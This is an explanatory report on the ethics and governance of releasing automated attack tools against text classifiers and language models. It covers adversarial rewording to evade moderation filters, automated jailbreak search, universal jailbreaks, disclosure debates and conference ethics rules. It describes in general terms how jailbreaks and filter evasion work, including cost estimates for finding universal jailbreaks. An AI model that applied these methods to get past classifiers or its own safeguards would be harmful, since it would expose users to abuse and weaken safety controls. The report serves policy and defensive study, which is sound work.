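# Releasing tools that generate attacks on language models and text classifiers: ethics, safeguards and governance

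## What are text attack tools, and what does releasing one involve?

A text attack tool is a program that automatically searches for text that makes a machine-learning model fail. The model may be a classifier, which sorts text into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", or a language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt and has usually been trained by its vendor to refuse some requests. Academic researchers, security companies and the vendors themselves build these tools, often for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses on behalf of its defenders. Anyone else who runs the tool can find the same weaknesses, so its builders have to decide what to publish, when, and to whom first. Security researchers have debated a similar decision about software flaws for decades, but their answers only partly apply to trained models.

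### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes an error it would not make on the original. Spam filters were an early target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations against these filters to 2004.

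An attacker who alters a photograph can make changes too small for a person to see. With text this is mostly impossible, since a reader can see a changed word, so researchers ask for something else: the altered text must still mean roughly what the original meant. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) gives the definition formally. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original text and $y$ its correct label. Then $x'$ is a valid adversarial example if

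$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon_{\min}$$

where Sim scores the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score. In practice another neural network often turns each text into a list of numbers, and Sim measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

Automatic attacks most often fail the similarity condition, because Sim is only a model's estimate of meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had human readers check the changes made by word-swapping attacks and found that most did not preserve the meaning. The paper argues that an attack with a 10–20% success rate and valid examples is worth much more than one that reaches 80–90% by inserting nonsensical words. A tool's reported success rate can therefore overstate both how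 weak the classifier is and how dangerous the tool is.

Researchers usually sort text attacks by the size of the edit (characters, words or whole sentences) and by the attacker's access to the model, as *destroR* (2025) does. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, while a black-box attack requires only submitting text and reading the result, which any customer of an online service can do. Vassilev and colleagues add that attacks often transfer between models, so an attacker can search for one on a downloadable model and then try it on a closed one.

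A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the usual form, in which the user wraps a forbidden request in additional text and the model answers a request it would otherwise have refused. A jailbreak is universal if the same additional text works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Others work for only one prompt or a handful. There is no label to check the answer against, so a person or a program has to judge whether it contains the harmful content or only sounds compliant.

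Many people have found jailbreaks by hand. In the automated version that Vassilev and colleagues describe, one model proposes prompts, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. The judgement guides the next round of proposals, so no person has to refine the prompts. Writing the program takes most of the skill. A user can then generate more attacks for little more than the price of the queries, and can run the program again after the vendor changes the model. Defenders benefit mainly because running the tool over a thousand requests lets them estimate how common failures are, which they can't do from a single jailbreak found by hand.

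Real attackers have not always used such techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, without optimisation. The study concerns images and is a few years old, so it is weak evidence about text tools now, but it is a reason not to assume that criminals adopt every published technique.

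### A hypothetical tool

Suppose a university group writes a program that rewords abusive posts until a social media platform's moderation classifier lets them through. The classifier gives each post an abuse score from 0 to 1, and the platform removes everything above 0.8. The program starts from a post that scores 0.95 and tries different wordings until one scores below 0.8 and still passes the similarity check. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. The program and numbers are invented, but the design is ordinary.

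The platform's own safety staff are the most obvious users of this rewording tool. They could run it on ten thousand posts that human moderators have already judged abusive and measure what share gets through after rewording. They could then add the reworded posts, correctly labelled, to the classifier's training data. Vassilev and colleagues regard this technique, called adversarial training, as one of the few resilient defences, though it usually leads to some loss of accuracy on ordinary text. An outside researcher could use the tool to compare two platforms, and a regulator could use it to check a platform's claims about its filter.

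A harasser could use the same program to keep reaching a person who relies on the filter for protection, and an organised campaign could use it to turn one message into thousands of variants. Someone whose complaint keeps triggering the filter because it quotes the abuse they received might want the tool just to get the complaint published.

Tools that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes are usually called dual-use, and they are common in security software. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote desktop programs, which help desks use to repair computers remotely and intruders use to keep access to a network. Vassilev and colleagues mention open-source programs that spoil images as training data. The developers intended them for artists who want to protect their copyright, but someone else could use them for sabotage.

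However, the platform can get more use out of the rewording tool than the harasser can. It can query its own classifier as often as it likes and change the classifier afterwards. The harasser has to work through ordinary accounts, which the platform can slow down or ban, and has no control over whether the classifier changes. How much this advantage helps depends on whether the platform has the staff to run the tool.

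### The five parts of a release

Releasing the tool can involve five things that the group could publish or withhold separately: the finding that the classifier is weak, a description of the method, the code, ready-made attacks, and the harmful outputs obtained. Researchers use the term "artifacts" for whatever they release with a paper, such as code, attack prompts, datasets or model outputs.

The finding alone might be that rewording gets 60% of abusive posts past a particular classifier. From this, the platform and its users learn not to rely on the filter alone. Attackers learn that rewording is worth trying, though those who evade filters for a living probably suspected that already.

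A description of the method lets other platforms judge whether their own classifiers share the problem, and other scientists check the claim and work on a defence. It also lets a competent programmer rebuild the tool. Lent and colleagues argue that this favours attackers, because malicious actors will always make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are often too busy running their systems.

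Releasing code spares everyone the work of rebuilding the tool. An engineer at the platform can run it against the current classifier and again after every retraining. The operator of a small forum can use it too, even without the skill to write it, but so can a harasser. The code also stays useful after the platform responds, because it can be run again to find attacks that the response missed.

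Ready-made attacks, here a file of 5,000 reworded posts that passed, go out of date much faster. The platform can immediately use them for testing and training, and many will stop working once it has trained on them. Until then, an attacker can paste them in with no skill and no queries, and some may work on other platforms too. For a chat model, the file would contain prompts. A universal jailbreak would make releasing it far more serious, because one prompt works for whatever request the next user has in mind, while a reworded post carries only its own message. CNAS also separates techniques from prompts in its proposed severity scale, where "diffusion" runs from an openly published technique to an openly published prompt.

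With a chat model, the harmful outputs are the answers that the jailbreak extracted. Publishing them lets readers check that the model really complied and did not produce confident nonsense that an automatic judge scored as a success. But if an answer is a working set of dangerous instructions, an attacker who has it needs neither the jailbreak nor the model. With the rewording tool, the attack and the output are largely the same text, because the post that passes the filter is itself the abuse. Publishing that post can hurt the people it is about, regardless of how any classifier scores it. The group could separately publish the classifier's score for each post, which would help the platform find where its filter is weakest but would also help an attacker find the wordings that pass by a wide margin.

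Some of these parts can be used to produce the others. Anyone with the code and access to the classifier can produce new attacks and new outputs, and anyone with a good enough description of the method can write the code with some effort. It is harder to work out the program from its outputs, such as 5,000 reworded posts. Publishing the method but withholding the code therefore makes the attack slower and harder to repeat, but not impossible.

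### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure, and the difference between a flaw and a tool

Computer security has an older debate between two policies for disclosing flaws. Under full disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw publishes the details to everyone as early as possible, so that potential victims know as much as attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended this policy in 2007, arguing that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The agreed waiting period is called an embargo. Supporters of both policies normally publish in the end, but they disagree about who should hear first and how long everyone else should wait.

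Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This could support letting the vendor finish a patch first or, as Lent and colleagues read it, giving defenders full information quickly because attackers will act fast. There is less dispute that reports from outsiders help. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on systems for reporting flaws in AI, cites studies in which disclosure by third parties improved security and greatly sped up the release of patches. Those studies cover ordinary software, where a patch is usually possible.

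Most of this argument concerned single flaws, but publishing a tool that finds many is different. If the university group reports one reworded post that got through, the platform can block that wording, and the report is then much less useful to an attacker. If the group instead hands over the tool, the platform can train on all 5,000 posts, but when the group runs the tool again, it finds more, though perhaps fewer than before and with more effort. It is hard to say when an embargo should end, because there is no obvious date on which publishing the tool becomes harmless. There is also no single vendor to inform, because the tool may work on any classifier it can query.

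A single abusive post that gets past a classifier may not be a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) separates security bugs in the software around a model from two kinds of failure in the model itself: errors, including one-off errors within the rate its makers expect, and design failures, where someone manipulates inputs to change the output. A classifier that is right 98% of the time will let some abuse through even when nobody is attacking it. The rewording tool provides evidence that a person can cause such errors at will, which is a much stronger claim about the classifier than one post can support, and the tool is also more useful to an attacker.

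### Why a weakness in a trained model is not an ordinary bug

A programmer can fix a typical software bug by correcting the code, and users who install the update are then safe from that bug. A model often has no line to correct, because its behaviour comes from its training data and the training process together. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report the conclusions of a 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, including that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make it worse at its ordinary job, or may not be feasible at all. They expect developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online more often and try to limit the damage.

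There are also theoretical reasons to doubt a complete fix. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore doesn't remove every such prompt. But the result doesn't show that anyone can find the prompt, and a vendor can tolerate prompts that nobody finds. CNAS describes mixed results in practice. In January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, though there were narrower jailbreaks. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a strong new attack that needs only a model's external responses, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. These cases involve different companies' systems, so they don't show that a single defence held and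 then failed, but they do suggest that a "fixed" system is fixed only against the attacks known so far.

It can be unclear whether there is anything to fix. Musser and colleagues start from a standard definition of a vulnerability, roughly any condition that lets someone violate a security policy, written or implied. They point out that it is hard to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. *FLARE-AI* similarly argues that models lack the clean division between exploited and unexploited states that software has.

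One weakness may also affect several vendors at once. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, described two such jailbreaks in its public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked, with almost identical wording, on the chat services of eight vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the other worked on seven. The notice rates each jailbreak as low in severity on its own but treats their spread as a risk in itself. Whether a vendor counts as affected depends on what is meant by a vulnerability. DeepSeek is on both lists, but it replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability, and the notice records its status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected".

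An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its maker can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people already have. Lent and colleagues note that older models such as Google's BERT are still widely used, and that some open models have no one actively maintaining them. If a hundred small forums filter posts with a downloaded classifier, privately telling its maker about a problem protects a forum only once that forum hears of it and replaces its copy. Some forums will have adjusted the model to their own posts, and Musser and colleagues observe that neither attacks nor remedies transfer reliably between such versions, so the rewording tool might work on one forum and fail on another.

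Researchers saw early that the disclosure practices of computer security might not carry over to machine learning. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They found that academics knew the flaws of the algorithms well but had no clear line of communication to the people who run the systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had gone further, raising the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make private disclosure of each new weakness unnecessary. Under that presumption, the finding that the platform's classifier can fail is hardly new, and the university group mainly has to decide what to do with the method, the code and the 5,000 posts.

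## Does publishing an attack tool help defenders more than attackers?

Hardly anyone has measured what happens after researchers publish a tool for attacking language models, so most arguments about the effects draw on experience with ordinary software. Security specialists have long disagreed about offensive security tools, which are publicly available programs for breaking into computer systems. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) describes the two positions. Critics think that public tools save attackers the work of developing their own, while supporters think that the tools teach newcomers and let defenders probe their own systems. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that very little evidence supported either view. More evidence exists now, but most of it concerns exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular software flaw.

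### Do defenders and vendors act faster?

One argument for publishing is that defenders have less time than attackers, as Lent and colleagues point out. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, an essay on the ethics of releasing such tools, Caudill asks whether users could tell that a flaw affects them without a tool to check, and whether withholding one would give them a false sense of security. If these worries are right, we would expect organisations to protect themselves sooner when attack code is public.

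Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* tested this with data on almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020 and records of when nearly 500 organisations applied the fixes. The organisations took 63 days on average to fix a vulnerability when exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. The rules that security products use to recognise an attack also tended to arrive later when the exploit came first. So early publication didn't speed up these defenders, but they couldn't install a patch before it existed. The analysts also compared code released before the patch with code released after it, so their result doesn't show whether releasing code after the patch gets people to install it sooner than releasing no code at all.

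A second argument for publishing is that vendors act only under pressure. The Cyentia analysts reject this too, but they can't really test it with their data, which show when owners installed patches rather than when vendors wrote them. The studies cited in *FLARE-AI* support the argument, but they cover outside disclosure in general rather than the release of tools.

For language models, the evidence is mainly anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. They also credit outside pressure for Anthropic's decision to open a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but that pressure came from the US government,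 which had reportedly suspended access to an Anthropic model, and not from a published tool. Neither case shows that publishing would have worked, though a researcher whose private report gets no answer might understandably publish to force a fix.

### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Supporters of publication also argue that if attackers already have a method, or soon will, withholding it only keeps defenders ignorant. There is good evidence that attackers often don't wait for researchers to publish. For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel kept about 300 cloud servers running at any time for two years and recorded the unsolicited traffic they received. They identified attempts to exploit 63 newly published vulnerabilities. A public exploit existed before the first attack they saw in only 39% of cases. They may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere, which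 would make the true figure lower.

However, the first attacker may be unusually skilled. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to find 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterwards, many more people joined in, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The study measured the effect of disclosing the flaws, so it doesn't isolate what a ready-made tool would add.

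The later wave is also easier to stop. Pauley and colleagues found that a detection rule existed before the first observed attack in only 56% of cases, but that such rules would have caught 95% of the attack traffic they recorded if defenders had installed each one immediately. Most attacks came late enough for a quickly installed rule to stop them. This is encouraging for software, where a rule can recognise a known exploit fairly reliably, but less so for a model that someone can attack again with different wording.

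Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that an attacker would acquire the knowledge even without the publication. They accept that this reduces the harm of publishing, but they think researchers overuse the argument. State agencies may well be able to reproduce a result, but researchers should consider everyone who might misuse it, and most of those people have less talent and computing power. Many groups can also rebuild a program from a paper, but perhaps very few outside research could have come up with the original idea.

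They go further on the common argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise every group could justify its own release by saying that another would publish anyway, and the method would come out even if all of them thought it should not. This seems right as a rule for a research community, but a single group that can't influence the others may withhold the method and still see it published a month later.

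If a method is so obvious that attackers will find it, a well-staffed platform has probably found it too, so publishing it does little good or harm. Publication helps most when attackers already use a method that defenders would otherwise have missed.

### What happens when exploit code is public

The main argument against publishing is that a tool lets people attack who otherwise couldn't. Cyentia Institute's figures seem to support this. Among vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, exploitation happened 98 days earlier on average. The analysts concluded that releasing exploit code helps attackers more than defenders.

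There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. Kenna Security, which sells software for prioritising vulnerabilities, commissioned the work and supplied the data. More importantly, people prefer to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, and those flaws would attract more attacks anyway. When the analysts compared only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap grew to nearly 30 times. Those flaws are more alike in kind, but the narrower comparison still doesn't account for how many people use the software.

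The 98 days could also have a different cause. Exploit code sometimes appears before a patch because attackers are already using the flaw and someone has noticed. In that case, the early attacks led to the early publication. The analysts write that they ruled out all other explanations, but they tested only whether early code leads to earlier patching or earlier detection, not whether early attacks lead to earlier publication.

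Most public exploit code goes unused. Of the vulnerabilities in the sample, 6.5% had exploit code, 3.7% were attacked and 1.3% had both. From these figures, attackers exploited about one in five flaws that had public code and about one in forty of the rest, so flaws with public code were nearly eight times as likely to be exploited. Cyentia Institute's first *Prioritization to Prediction* report, using older data, had put the ratio at seven. But about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) similarly describes public code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", since many attackers use code that they never publish.

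Ease of use may matter more than whether code is public. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) warns that public exploit databases may reveal little about actual attacks, while exploits in the kits that criminals buy do appear in real attacks. Kit sellers presumably choose exploits that work, so packaging is not the only reason these exploits are used. Still, releasing a polished tool with instructions probably has greater consequences than posting a rough demonstration.

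Timing also matters because fixes lag. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found that only about 4% of vulnerabilities get public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, it took a median of two days, but the mean was 91 because some of it came much later. Defenders can be faster than attackers. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, also by Cyentia, found that organisations fixed half of their vulnerable machines in about a month, while attackers took two and a half months to spread as far. But these are averages, and in the later volume organisations took about 22 days to close half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. For the slower products, a researcher who waits for the patch before publishing still publishes while most users are exposed. The analysts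 recommend leaving more time between the patch and the exploit.

### Attack tools in real intrusions

An exploit usually works on one flaw, while an attack tool can be useful for years. Litvak's research is therefore more relevant here, because he looked for general-purpose offensive tools in real malware. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), his team at the security company Intezer compared code from 80 open-source projects with thousands of malware samples already linked to known groups. They added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports.

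Attackers at every level of skill used the published tools. The least capable groups pasted in code that they hardly understood, often leaving incriminating text in it. Ordinary criminals adapted the tools to their needs, partly because this was cheaper than writing their own. The most capable groups built them into their own software or used them selectively. One such group, Turla, started its intrusions with Metasploit, a popular attack framework. If the attempt failed, defenders would find only traces of a program that anyone might have used. Turla could presumably have written its own software, so the public tool gave it anonymity rather than a new ability. Releasing a tool can therefore help even attackers who would have found the method anyway.

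Defenders also benefited, because code that many groups share is easier to recognise. Intezer found nearly undetected malware from Lazarus, another hacking group, by searching for one public library. Litvak still doubted that tools which bundle everything an intruder needs do much good. His map of which groups used which tools doesn't measure how many intrusions would have failed without them.

Mario Silic's *Dual-use open source security software in organizations* (2013) combined three sources of data and found that easy-to-use tools facilitated breaches, but that organisations also used them as a powerful defence. The study leaves open which effect is larger. Silic and Back interviewed hackers and security professionals for *Information Security and Open Source Dual Use Security Software* (2013). The professionals generally trusted open-source security tools, but large organisations avoided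 adopting them. If that is still true, some of the defenders with the most to protect may get little from a free tool, though they could gain indirectly if consultants or vendors use it for them.

### Which conditions decide the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe asked why disclosure seems to work for software flaws and whether the same reasons apply to AI. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed the language of software disclosure. Their analysis covers only whether publication raises or lowers misuse, not the wider benefits of open science, which could justify publishing even when misuse rises.

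Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A new idea helps capable attackers who hadn't quite reached it themselves, while code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since capable ones could write it from the paper.

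Whether publication helps defenders depends on the same two conditions, and also on whether it brings more people to work on the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and whether defenders can spread that solution easily. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because patches tend to be quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building.

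Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals once used artificial speech, for example, to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. No software update can remove that habit, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Software that detects AI-generated material helps only partly, because attackers can test their output against the detector and keep whatever passes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

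They were mostly discussing AI systems that people use to attack society, though, while an attack tool targets the AI system itself. The difference matters because a company that runs a chat model or a moderation filter can change it for every user at once, so it doesn't have to wait 900 days for customers to install a fix. Fixes are easier to distribute for hosted models than for much ordinary software, but a full solution is less likely to exist. Open-weight models do badly on both counts.

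Specialists disagree about how easily jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They disagree with Google's position that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Both sides may be partly right, because a vendor can quickly block a known jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it.

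### What is known about language models

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley that Gleave leads, has come fairly close to measuring how much automation helps an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

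An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safety. They held some attacks back, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

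These prices assume that the attacker already has the toolkit. Measuring how much its publication would help attackers also requires knowing the cost to someone who starts without it. But some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says a person could find in about fifteen minutes. The argument that attackers would find a jailbreak anyway is therefore fairly strong for another one of this kind against Grok 4.5. It is much weaker for a universal jailbreak that works on Claude Fable 5, because publishing one would give everyone something that apparently costs thousands of dollars to find.

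FAR.AI's other finding complicates the argument that publication pressures companies to improve their defences. Every weakness its researchers found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. Although the attacks and the defences were both public knowledge, two large companies still had models that could be broken for a few hundred dollars or less. General publication evidently didn't put enough pressure on them. A ranking that names each company might, but companies can be ranked on published test results without anyone releasing the toolkit.

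Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear from them whether the methods came from research tools, public forums or trial and error. They are still some evidence that dangerous people are interested in jailbreaks. If Boko Haram has to train its members, the skill is probably still scarce, and a program that replaced the training would be useful to the group. This is an inference, and nobody has documented a program being used this way.

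### An example with invented numbers

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show how these conditions interact. A platform filters abusive posts, and each abusive post that gets past the filter counts as one attack. People who already know a trick for passing the filter get 100 posts through each week. A research group has built a tool that finds such posts automatically, and publishing it would let newcomers get another 50 a week through. Publication would also lead the platform to introduce a fix after 4 weeks instead of 30. The count covers 52 weeks.

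Let $e$ be the share of these attacks that the fix stops. Publishing prevents attacks during the 26 weeks by which the fix comes earlier:

$$\text{prevented} = 100 \times e \times 26$$

It enables the newcomers' attacks for 4 weeks at full strength, and afterwards whatever still gets past the fix for 48 weeks:

$$\text{enabled} = 50 \times 4 + 50 \times (1-e) \times 48$$

In one hypothetical case, the trick relies on an ordinary programming error in the software around the filter, which an engineer can correct completely, so $e = 1$. In a second, it relies on the trained model's poor detection of reworded abuse, and retraining stops only 30% of the attacks.

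| Invented example, one year | Fixable flaw | No full fix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks the fix stops | 100% | 30% |
| Attacks enabled before the fix | 200 | 200 |
| Attacks enabled after the fix | 0 | 1,680 |
| Attacks prevented by the earlier fix | 2,600 | 780 |
| Net effect of publishing | 2,400 fewer attacks | 1,100 more attacks |

The two columns differ only in how well the fix works, and that changes whether publication increases or reduces attacks. With the other numbers unchanged, publication reduces attacks if the fix stops more than 52% of them.

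The number of new attackers matters too, particularly when the flaw has no full fix. If most attackers already knew the method and publication added only 20 attacks a week instead of 50, publishing would do slightly more good than harm even in that case. For the fixable flaw, publication would have to add more than 650 attacks a week to do net harm. Whether attackers would find the method anyway can therefore change the answer when there is no full fix, but it hardly matters for the fixable flaw.

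The calculation treats all attacks as equally bad. This is tolerable for abusive posts, but the harm from a single jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a weapon could outweigh the benefit of preventing thousands of insults. The calculation also ignores other platforms, which might learn from the release or might never fix their own weaknesses.

So far, the comparison has assumed that the platform would take 30 weeks to act if the group stayed silent. If a private report would instead get the same fix in 6 weeks, publishing immediately would bring the fix forward by only 2 weeks. For the fixable flaw, this would prevent 200 attacks and enable another 200, leaving the total unchanged. The group could avoid the 200 attacks that the tool would enable by waiting until week 6 to publish. Waiting helps much less with the flaw that has no full fix, because the tool would still enable 1,610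 attacks over the rest of the year.

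## Which ethical codes and checklists apply to attack research?

No single code governs the release of attack tools. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference must follow that conference's rules, which often refer them to a professional society's code or a general framework for ethical research. Someone who only uploads a tool to a code-sharing site doesn't have to satisfy any reviewer. The codes mostly list what researchers should consider before publishing and leave the decision to them.

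### The Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, an American guide to ethical medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks. It keeps the Belmont Report's three principles and adds a fourth. American rules on human subjects apply when a researcher gets data by interacting with a living person, or obtains private information that identifies one. An attack on a classifier may involve neither, but *The Menlo Report* argues that the need for ethical scrutiny should depend instead on whether the work could harm people, including people who never took part in it.

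Researchers first list everyone the research might affect. This includes malicious actors, because researchers should work out how such people could use the results and try to limit the damage. The researchers then apply the four principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, usually by obtaining their informed consent, and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. It also covers people the research affects but does not target. For the rewording tool, these would include the users who rely on the filter and the people insulted in the 5,000 abusive posts. An ethics board can waive consent when obtaining it is impracticable, and a platform can sometimes consent on its users' behalf. Platform consent works better for an experiment on one platform than for a release, since no platform can consent for the users of all the others.

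Beneficence means assessing the probable harms and benefits for everyone on the list, then reducing the harms and increasing the benefits. Dittrich and colleagues propose the standard of a "reasonable researcher", who uses the skill and judgement that the research community expects but doesn't have to eliminate every risk. Researchers have to point out plausible risks themselves rather than leave this to reviewers. They should also prepare for things going wrong, for example by keeping a list of people to notify. A group that releases an attack tool could decide in advance whom to contact if harassers start using it.

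In medical research, justice mostly means fairness in choosing subjects and in distributing a study's benefits and burdens. Dittrich and colleagues also apply the principle to disclosing vulnerabilities, which may burden developers and, in the short term, benefit malicious actors more than developers or users. Releasing the rewording tool could be unfair to small forums. A large platform could retrain its classifier within weeks, while a forum with no technical staff might get only the extra abuse. The total number of attacks would not show this difference.

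The fourth principle is respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to their work and be open about their methods and results. If laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need an ethical justification for what they do and must accept the consequences. Dittrich and colleagues want researchers to share data and results responsibly, with controls that depend on the risks and benefits. This supports withholding part of a release, but it doesn't help a group decide which part.

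The Menlo Report deliberately recommended no means of enforcement, and conferences were slow to adopt it. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and found no mention of the report until 2022, ten years after it came out. The 20 researchers interviewed for the study found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

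### The ACM code and the language-processing conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), has adopted the general code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) quote the part closest to the release of tools, under which computing professionals should consider whether the results of their work "will be used in socially responsible ways". A group can meet this requirement by considering misuse, whether it then publishes everything or nothing.

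Lent and colleagues accept that a general code can't settle every case, but they worry about researchers who have little other guidance. They compare these researchers to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission in order to improve security and rely on their own moral judgment. Most researchers who attack language models have no mandate from the organisations that run the models, and they don't answer directly to the people who would be harmed if their work were misused.

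Conference checklists could add some of the detail. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system that ACL conferences share, has a checklist for responsible research, and so does NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kaffee and colleagues examined such checklists in 2023 and found that none yet covered dual use. ACL conferences had recently made ethical impact statements mandatory, but ethical review in the field still focused on study participants, such as paid annotators, and rarely considered effects on society.

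### What the security conferences require

The leading security conferences have more formal procedures. Hantke and colleagues describe those at USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, which each have a research ethics committee. An ordinary reviewer first flags a paper that raises ethical concerns. One or two committee members then read it, ask the authors questions and make a recommendation. The programme committee chairs make the final decision, and they sometimes accept a controversial paper and publish a statement on its ethics with it. ACM CCS has no central ethics committee and gives this job to the chairs of each research area.

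USENIX Security has changed its rules repeatedly. In 2025 it became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. According to Hantke and colleagues, the requirement surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it is more reliable for catching missing sections than irresponsible releases. Some of the researchers Hantke's team interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage authors to have a language model write the section.

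USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need only limited analysis, and want authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, including the implications of its results, and the committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. A new attack tool would presumably get more scrutiny than a routine study, but its authors can now submit the paper without any written ethical analysis.

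The symposium is stricter about artifacts. Every paper must have an appendix that lists its artifacts and explains how to get each one or why the authors can't provide it. Acceptance depends on the authors making public any artifact they can. They may withhold one because of "adversarial risk", among other reasons, but the organisers still want them to share it with the reviewers in confidence if at all possible. An attack tool can therefore go through peer review without becoming public.

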